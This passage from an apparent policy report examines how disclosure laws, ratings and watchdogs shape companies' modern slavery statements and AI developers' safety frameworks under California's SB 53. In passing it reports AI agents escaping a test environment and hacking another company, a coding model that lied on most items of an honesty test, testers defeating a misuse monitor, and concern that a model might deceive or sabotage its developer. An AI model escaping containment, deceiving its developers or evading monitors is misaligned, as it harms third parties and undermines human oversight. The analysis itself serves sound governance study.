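It is also doubtful that the outreach caused even this. Most of the rise came in 2022, when the government apparently did less outreach. The study had no comparison group, and companies could submit their 2020 statements only after the registry had opened, so the 2020 entries are a flawed baseline. Entries also fell from 14,989 for 2021 to 7,600 for 2022. If the companies that submitted without a fresh reminder were the more diligent ones, the average would have risen without any company improving.

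The outreach probably persuaded more companies to use the registry. But the later fall in entries may exaggerate this effect, because Carle and Brewer collected their data in January 2023, when companies still had months to submit statements for 2022.

The entries also show that a company can select "yes" for a topic while disclosing little about it. Companies selected "yes" for due diligence in 98 per cent of entries and for risk assessment in 96 per cent. When Pinnington and colleagues scored the statements of 95 government suppliers, more than 30 per cent fell short of the basic level on each of these topics. A single sentence on due diligence might justify a "yes", and although the two samples differ, that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Only 16 per cent of registry entries mentioned social audits, which require a company to pay someone to visit a workplace.

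Carle and Brewer also roughly test whether a senior signature makes a company take the statement more seriously. After they allowed for turnover and reporting experience, entries approved by a chief executive covered only 0.05 more of the six topics than other entries. A chief executive's approval might make a statement more accurate without adding topics, but this result gives little reason to expect a large effect.

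### Whether the market enforces disclosure

Harris and Nolan (2022), in *Outsourcing the enforcement of modern slavery*, argue that disclosure laws leave enforcement to the market and define that market too narrowly. If shoppers do not read companies' statements on modern slavery and investors do not expect slavery to affect profits, a company that writes a poor statement faces no penalty from the market. Harris and Nolan contrast disclosure laws with the laws against foreign bribery and illegal logging, which have other means of enforcement.

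Some British anti-slavery campaigners read companies' modern slavery statements and score companies on them, and they value having something to assess. But campaigners have complained that they cannot check conditions in some retailers' factories because the retailers keep the locations secret for commercial reasons. They also complained that most companies treat modern slavery as a risk to the business and give less thought to the risk to workers.

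The best reply to Harris and Nolan comes from investors. Since 2020 the British investment manager Rathbones has led a coalition called Votes Against Slavery, which grew from 20 investors to 168 by 2025. In the early years a campaign group, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, helped by assessing FTSE 350 statements against the Act's minimum requirements and giving Rathbones the results, according to its *Rathbones Investment Management uses BHRRC Modern Slavery Registry*. Rathbones then planned to write to the board of each company that fell short, explaining the fault and warning that investors might refuse to approve the annual report and accounts.

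Companies respond to these letters. In 2021 the coalition targeted 61 FTSE 350 companies, all of which later complied, according to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Dame Sara Thornton welcomes Rathbones Group Plc Votes Against Slavery report*. In 2024 it targeted 32 more, along with 126 smaller companies on London's AIM market. Rathbones' *Votes Against Slavery 2024-5* reports that 31 of the 32 and 81 of the 126 had complied by the end of the year. Rathbones has since said that it will vote against the re-election of the entire board at FTSE 350 companies that still do not comply.

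However, compliance here meant meeting four formal requirements: board approval, a director's signature, an up-to-date statement and a link on the homepage. All 32 FTSE 350 companies already had a statement. The drinks company C&C had left its chief executive's signature off the published version, although it said the chief executive had signed the statement and the board had approved it. It added the signature, then the chief executive's job title after Rathbones noticed that this was missing too. These edits brought the statement into line with the law without requiring C&C to change anything else.

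The letters had more room to improve reporting on AIM, where 34 of the targeted companies had published no statement. Even there, a new statement is only a change in reporting. Improvements in reporting can also lapse. Rathbones had worked with the investment company Personal Assets Trust since 2022 and had praised its statement, but by 2024 the statement was out of date.

Rathbones deliberately focused its campaign on what its head of stewardship called "a specific, measurable aspect of legal compliance", hoping that success would lead to discussions about reducing slavery itself. Some of these discussions followed. In 2024 Rathbones met 14 of the companies it had targeted, including AB Dynamics, which makes vehicle-testing equipment. Rathbones recommended better supplier audits and more training. In January 2025 the company's chief lawyer asked for help finding a trainer, and a human rights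 organisation agreed to design a course. A fault in a document had led to a change in procedure, though this does not show that AB Dynamics treated any supplier differently.

When outsiders press a company about a document, the company tends to improve whatever they check, because that is the cheapest way to end the pressure. Suppose a company could add a missing signature for £100 or map its suppliers for £200,000. If its investors' letter complains only about the signature, the company can end the pressure for £100. Reviewers also have good reason to check for signatures, because the company cannot dispute whether one is there.

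*Essays on modern slavery*, a thesis at the University of Nottingham, found less transparent reporting at companies with stable institutional shareholders. One possible reason is that long-term shareholders can question managers in private, so they need public statements less. By contrast, *Labour rights movements and modern slavery audit disclosures within global supply chains* linked protests and media scrutiny to clearer disclosure about slavery audits. Such disclosure is more useful than a signature on a statement because it can show readers how the company looked for abuse.

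Public buyers could apply more pressure than either group because they can withhold contracts, but most of the government suppliers that Pinnington and colleagues studied still reported little.

### Ratings of AI developers

Shoppers and shareholders have a much smaller part in the documented pressure on AI developers. The most systematic readers are organisations that rate them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risk evaluations and use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe three editions:

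| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 | Source of information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers collected public information | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports | Same as 2023 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven developers submitted reports; researchers collected information on six | Substantially revised |

The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the clearest documented case of a rater changing what AI developers publish. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes to prepare their reports. The researchers asked developers for this information directly and spent months discussing it with their staff, which probably achieved more than publishing a low score alone would have.

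Some of the new openness did not last. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although the revised indicators make these falls hard to interpret. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, a rating can discourage a developer from falling far behind its competitors but does little to make it more open than them.

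The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, rates safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time for the previous edition. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can earn credit by cooperating with the rater.

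Some companies are willing to accept a bad grade. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. Mistral finished last and told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The institute notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines are at least as likely as the index to have prompted the changes, though the index could have influenced what the companies added.

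The ratings did not prevent the four highest-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, from weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development if their models came close to specified dangers. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. A developer that drops the commitment risks a lower grade, but one that pauses alone could lose customers to its competitors. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

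### Employees and whistleblower channels

Unlike a rater, an employee can compare a framework with what the company did. But SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only certain safety staff, and Winshell reports that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

A company's written protections may also differ from how it treats its critics. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores, but found that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. The index grades a company's whistleblowing record separately from its policy, so it showed a gap that checking only whether the policy existed would have missed.

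Employees' influence is hard to measure because its successes can go unseen. If a tester uses the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires and managers then delay a release, the public may never learn why. A shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that these channels fail. The cases that do become public may mostly be failures, since employees have more reason to go to a journalist after managers have ignored an internal report.

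### Watchdogs, investors, customers and governments

Watchdogs that keep old versions of AI policies make it harder for developers to weaken a promise unnoticed. Zhu found that developers' own lists of changes tend to leave out the unfavourable ones. Watchdogs can also compare a framework with what a developer publishes about a new model, as in the 2026 complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer can respond to such a complaint by keeping the promise next time or by making it vaguer.

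There is much less evidence that investors have changed AI developers' frameworks than that they have changed companies' modern slavery statements. Investors could copy Rathbones' method, since SB 53 has requirements that are just as easy to check, such as publishing a justification within 30 days of a material change. But a threatened vote puts little pressure on a company whose founder controls most of the votes. The modern slavery campaign also suggests that investors would get developers to publish frameworks on time and explain them properly well before persuading them to make safer models.

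Customers may have more influence. In the 2025 transparency index, developers that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, disclosed considerably more than those that serve consumers. Business customers may demand documentation before they buy, but these developers may also differ in other ways that make disclosure easier.

A large customer can also press for fewer safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Losing a contract over safeguards is much stronger evidence of commitment than a paragraph in a policy. However, between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses.

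The clearest case of outside pressure changing a release came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security. The department used an export-control directive, so the case shows what a government can do with a direct legal order but provides little evidence about the influence of safety frameworks.

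Legislators can also turn a rater's criteria into legal requirements. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 transparency index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models. A developer that could ignore a rater's question with little consequence faces a penalty once a statute requires an answer. This may be the most important way ratings affect developers that do not care about their grades.

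### Separating pressure from size

The companies under the most scrutiny also tend to be the largest, so they have more staff to write statements, more suppliers to inspect and more to lose from a scandal. A retailer with twenty sustainability staff may write a better statement than a manufacturer with one, whether or not campaigners put pressure on it. Flynn and Walker's comparison between the FTSE 100 and the FTSE 250 cannot separate the effect of scrutiny from the effect of size. Campaigners also choose their targets. Their pressure will look less effective than it is if they choose the worst companies, and more effective if they choose the ones most likely to respond.

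Votes Against Slavery could run a much better test. Each year it lists companies that break the rules, so it could write to a random half in March and the rest in September, then compare the two groups before the second letters go out. Without such a comparison, nobody knows how many companies would have corrected their statements anyway. Of the 32 FTSE 350 companies on the 2024 list, 13 had an out-of-date statement, which companies often fix when they publish their next annual one. Rathbones rechecks its list before sending the letters because some companies publish new statements in the meantime.

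There are too few large AI developers for such an experiment, but researchers could compare different items in the same developer's documents. If ratings influence reporting, developers should improve more on the items that raters score than on the items they ignore. The transparency index changed many of its indicators in 2025 and the average score fell, as we would expect if developers had improved mainly on the old indicators. Harder questions, a different set of companies and missing reports could also explain the fall. An edition that kept the 2025 indicators would show whether developers had caught up on the new ones.

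In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on how they govern military use. Developers would find it harder to raise their grades on these indicators through paperwork alone, so higher grades would be better evidence of changed conduct than a longer framework would be.

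## What AI developers' frameworks commit them to and how they are revised

SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable, so its effect depends on what the developer has promised and how easily it can change the promise. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most AI risk management was still voluntary. Two detailed studies have since examined these documents, one scoring their contents and the other tracing how developers changed them. Many of the promises were too loose for an outsider to tell whether the developer had kept them, and when developers changed an existing promise, they usually weakened it.

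### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover, for example, whether a company defines the most risk it will accept, who can stop a release, and whether outside auditors check its work. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

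Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set the benchmark above current practice in a young industry. They calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best text in any framework for each criterion. Companies could therefore promise much more using only text that already exists.

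The 54 per cent figure may overstate what the leading developers could easily promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company under less scrutiny may find it easier to publish an ambitious promise. SaferAI, which ran the study, also disclosed that it had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. G42 came third overall and scored highest on outside audits and on having a risk committee.

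The frameworks were weakest at setting the numerical limits that readers most need. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before the company held back a model. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that could succeed. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

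Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may not reflect practice. A developer would score well with a detailed framework that nobody followed, and badly with a short one even if its staff were careful. They also scored whether a promise was present, not its quality, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set so high that no model would reach it.

The scores are out of date for half of the companies, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have since published new versions of their frameworks. Nobody seems to have rescored them on the same criteria. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over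 decisions. These criticisms are similar to the earlier ones, but the index uses different criteria, so its results don't show whether the earlier scores would have risen.

### Why a broken promise is hard to identify

An outsider can identify a broken promise only if the text makes clear what the developer must do and when. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". xAI would decide whether a risk was unjustifiable, and even then it could leave the system running without violating the framework.

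A change of verb can have the same effect. Google DeepMind's framework once stated that a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". If the company found a new weakness in testing and left the safety case unchanged, it would have broken the first commitment but not the second, which lets it decide whether an update is necessary.

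Other promises depend on undefined terms or on what competitors do. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining the term. Its threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that matched a competitor's dangerous capability might not meet it. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added clauses that take competitors into account.

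The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends such clauses by arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But when several developers have these clauses, one developer's lapse can release the others from their promises. Outsiders also have little chance of proving that a developer misjudged its competitors' safeguards.

A specific promise is easier to check. In a draft framework, xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results. It then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually publish such results, and Stelling and colleagues could cite this as a failure to follow through. The next month xAI published its final framework, which replaced "would" with "may" in several promises. It also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft that Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. This is what we would expect if xAI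 had lowered its standard after seeing the results, but the earlier text was only a draft, and xAI may have planned the changes before it had the results.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them to account. Flexible wording makes sense for a company that is still finding out which safeguards work, but it is a problem for SB 53 because the Attorney General can enforce only what the developer has promised.

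### Counting unannounced changes

A developer can also get out of a commitment by rewriting it. Zhu collected 43 versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks, along with the changelogs and announcements in which the companies described their revisions. Seven companies had published more than one version. For twelve of their revisions, Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new.

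The unit of the study is a single commitment, meaning any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. A plain description such as "we test every model" counts as a firm commitment. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how binding it is
- what the developer will disclose
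- what follows from a given result

Replacing "will" with "shall" is therefore immaterial, and replacing "will" with "may" is material.

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision without comparing the two texts. The change was announced if the account showed that this commitment had changed in this direction. It was partly announced if the account identified the commitment or its general subject but not how it had changed, and silent if the account mentioned neither. Some examples:

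| Developer and revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced in the changelog |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates | Threshold at progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Partly announced: definitions "sharpened" |
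| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Partly announced: "adjusting the update cadence" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Silent |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below one in two on a named test | Risk criteria with no number | No account found |

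The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number that were silent and *P* the number that were partly announced, then

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent, 134 partly announced and 140 announced. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30 per cent (118/392). The strict rate also counts the partly announced ones and is 64 per cent (252/392).

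The lenient rate matters more for a journalist or campaigner who has time to compare versions, because they can use a partial announcement to work out where to look. The strict rate describes what a reader misses by relying on the developer's account alone. Anyone with both versions can find a silent change, whichever rate is used. Both rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

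Anthropic's explanation of its largest revision ran to more than 14,000 words but, by the strict measure, left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced. A marked-up copy of the text works better because it shows every edit. Anthropic published one for its next revision, and it marked all five material changes, including two that the accompanying prose did not fully identify.

The main weakness of the study is that one person designed the rules and made the final decisions. AI models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second human coded the changes. The models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

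Agreement was high on whether a change was material but low on whether the developer had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two models that coded a sample of 50 commitments scored 0.94 and 1.00 on materiality, but 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement, below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions.

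Most of that disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate. On the same sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent from Zhu's codes. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Developers' accounts therefore fairly clearly leave out a lot, but the share of changes they omit entirely is uncertain.

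### Whether promises became weaker

Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these (75 per cent), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The 230 include changes that made one part of a commitment stricter and another looser, which Zhu counted as weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 per cent.

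The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share of weakening changes would fall to about 48 per cent. This would be too generous, because a new commitment to publish a report does not make up for dropping a commitment to withhold a dangerous model. A third of the new commitments also came from a single revision by Meta. Still, developers added many commitments while loosening existing ones.

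Some of the promises that developers dropped were unusually easy to check. Stelling and colleagues had given Anthropic and Naver the highest scores for specifying when they would retest their models. Anthropic's triggers were six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model. Naver aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Both companies had replaced these triggers by July 2026. Anthropic switched to a risk report every three to six months, a schedule that is still easy to check. Naver switched to assessments before and after launch.

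Developers were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one, as decoupling predicts. By the strict measure, they left 70 per cent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33 per cent for weakenings and 30 per cent for strengthenings. Developers mentioned the subjects of weakened and strengthened promises about equally often, but they were less likely to make clear that a promise had become weaker than that one had become stronger. One example is Google DeepMind's "sharpened" threshold, which lost its only number. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, though some of these contained very few strengthenings, such as OpenAI's, which had two.

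### Before and after SB 53 took effect

SB 53's duty to justify material modifications took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60 per cent for revisions before then and 67 per cent for revisions afterwards. These rates give no sign that the law made developers more open, but they are not good evidence that it failed.

The comparison is between three revisions made before the law and five made after it, and the two groups come from different sets of companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Of the two companies that appear in both, Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent.

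The figures also omit revisions for which the rate was undefined or zero by definition. Zhu found no account of any of xAI's four revisions. If all of xAI's changes counted as silent, the rates would be 69 per cent before the law and 72 per cent after, which nearly closes the gap. Including the five revisions for which Anthropic published marked-up copies would have the opposite effect, because they count as fully announced and four of them came after the law took effect. Anthropic began publishing marked-up copies in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the Act probably does not explain the practice.

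Even perfect compliance might not lower the rate, because the Act requires developers to give a reason for a modification but not to list what changed. xAI's June 2026 revision contained 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If the duty to give a reason applied to that document and xAI published no justification anywhere, the company would appear to have broken the law. Zhu does not allege this, and the Act does not define a material modification.

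Microsoft's framework provides clearer evidence that regulation affected the text. The company had promised to discuss improvements every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a review only once a year, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to weaken its voluntary promise.

### Separate documents for the law

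When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023, as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But in December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and said that the older document would remain its "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and other laws. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements.

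A company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend keeping its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the company could be fined up to $1 million for breaking a promise in it, but not for breaking the same promise in the voluntary policy. The Act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both. No court has decided whether a developer can divide its promises in this way.

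OpenAI's legal document is cautiously worded. The company estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" and draws on outside experts "as available and appropriate". The document has a firm rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold through "a holistic judgment", so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the rule. OpenAI's voluntary framework also left many safeguards optional, so fear of fines may not explain this caution.

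The legal documents are narrower than the voluntary ones in some respects but broader in others. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the company dropped from its voluntary policy in February 2026. A law that lists required subjects can keep a company writing about a risk that its voluntary policy no longer covers.

One of Anthropic's promises became less specific when it moved from the company's voluntary policy to its compliance framework. The policy had described plans for security audits that Anthropic expected to include sample checks of its controls and attacks by renowned experts. After Anthropic revised the policy, Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, which states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The state can enforce the new version, however. Anthropic's account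 of the revision did not mention the move.

In December, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". But it is hard to verify whether Anthropic has weakened the commitments in its own compliance framework. By July 2026 the company had revised the framework three times and listed the changes in a changelog. In one entry, Anthropic wrote that it had changed its risk tiers to "better align with our evolving threat models", but did not state whether they became stricter. Readers could not compare the tiers themselves because Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website.

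Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly wrote second documents because of legal duties, judging by the timing and the companies' own explanations. It is less clear that this weakened their promises. Microsoft kept a single framework and cut its reviews to the legal minimum, so a separate voluntary policy might protect stronger promises from similar cuts. Future revisions will provide a better test. If companies keep moving their most specific promises out of the documents that the state can enforce, the law will be discouraging the kind of promise it depends on.

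### Whether loosening a promise can be learning

Anthropic made the most prominent revision less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Its earlier policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a specified level of capability, and implied that the company would pause if it could not introduce them. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It also separated the safeguards that Anthropic would adopt alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Protection against governments stealing model weights became one of the recommendations.

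Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

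In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say the company had two further reasons. If it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Coglianese and Lazer identified the same problem in other industries, where a duty to fix hazards can discourage companies from looking for them.

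Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, initially disliked Anthropic's revision but came to support it. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to follow. The earlier policy already had an escape clause in a footnote, and the revision left existing safeguards in place. They still worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher and called the loosening of pause commitments "moving the goalposts", Axios reported.

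If a developer's revisions reflect learning, it should be able to point to a finding behind each change, and it should tighten promises that proved too weak as well as relax those that proved too strict. Anthropic's argument about biological tests meets the first condition because the company tried to measure a risk and found that it could not do so reliably. Its arguments about competitors and governments may be good reasons to revise a promise, but they concern the burden the promise places on Anthropic, not whether the safeguard is needed.

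The evidence on the second condition is less favourable. Anthropic materially changed 60 existing commitments in version 3, and it weakened, removed or moved 56 of them. These changes could still reflect learning if the original promises were too ambitious, and Anthropic also added 26 new ones. But its account of the changes left out 27 of the material ones, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping that promise, but it did not give one.

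Google DeepMind's record is more mixed. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced version 3 of its framework as the company's "most comprehensive approach yet", and it covered more kinds of risk. But Zhu counted 17 commitments that were weakened or removed and seven that were strengthened, and the company did not clearly announce any of the 17. The next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Revisions therefore do not always weaken a developer's commitments overall.

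Anthropic's experience is also some evidence that a framework can change what a developer does. The company credits its earlier policy with making staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, it developed filters that block dangerous content, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and the events predate SB 53, so they are better evidence for the value of a demanding promise than for the value of the law. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic set out many of its future plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not "hard commitments", so it can miss one and still launch a model.

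## What developers did in the first year of the California law

Two events in 2026 tested whether SB 53 affects what developers do as well as what they write. In February a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, but press accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

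These cases have no comparison group, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without the law. A case can still be good evidence that the law caused an event if the event would have been very unlikely without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would pause risky research after a serious breach 95 per cent of the time with SB 53 in force and 90 per cent of the time without it. A pause would then be almost no evidence that the law mattered. A document written to comply with SB 53 would almost never exist without SB 53, so it is strong evidence that the law influenced what developers write, but not that it influenced anything else they do.

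### How far companies kept voluntary promises

Developers had made safety promises to governments before any law required them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

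The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require publication, so a company with excellent security could score zero by keeping it secret. A high score could also reflect work that a company would have done without the commitments. OpenAI's first place therefore shows that it disclosed more than the others, and is weaker evidence of how it would treat a promise that became hard to keep.

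At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks and set limits on acceptable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. The other 12 published theirs without any threat of a fine, so SB 53 is not the reason those frameworks exist.

A published limit did not always prevent a release. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, with SB 53 in force, it removed the 50 per cent figure from its framework.

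Researchers could use the White House scores to build the comparison group that the cases lack. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect model weights, but some signatories of the White House commitments do not train models large enough for the law to cover. If a new round of scoring found that only the covered companies had improved on weight security, the disclosure laws would be a likely reason, though the scores would still measure only what companies disclose.

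### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, according to the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI was not certain that the model could remove the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

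Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI's policy is to release a High model only after putting safeguards in place. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically and required frequent users of its riskier functions to verify their identity. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six methods that worked on every sample request. OpenAI did not consider this a reason to delay the release. The safeguards are evidence that a framework can shape a release, but not that SB 53 shaped this one, because OpenAI's framework had required such safeguards since April 2025.

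The complaint concerned a different risk, that the model itself might deceive its developer or sabotage its work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI developers' safety policies, argued that the High rating also triggered safeguards against this kind of misalignment, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. The dispute turns on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has one column for risks and another for the safeguards they require. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides' arguments:

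| Question | Framework's wording | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does OpenAI need misalignment safeguards? | The safeguards column requires them for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model. The risk column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. | Whenever a model is High for cybersecurity | Only when a High model also has long-range autonomy |
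| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | The ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction | OpenAI cannot show that it did not, and an earlier model already led tests of autonomous work | It did not show this ability on substitute tests, and internal experts agreed |
| Were adequate safeguards in place? | The safeguards must meet a "High standard" | No | Its monitoring would not have been enough, but the framework did not require more |

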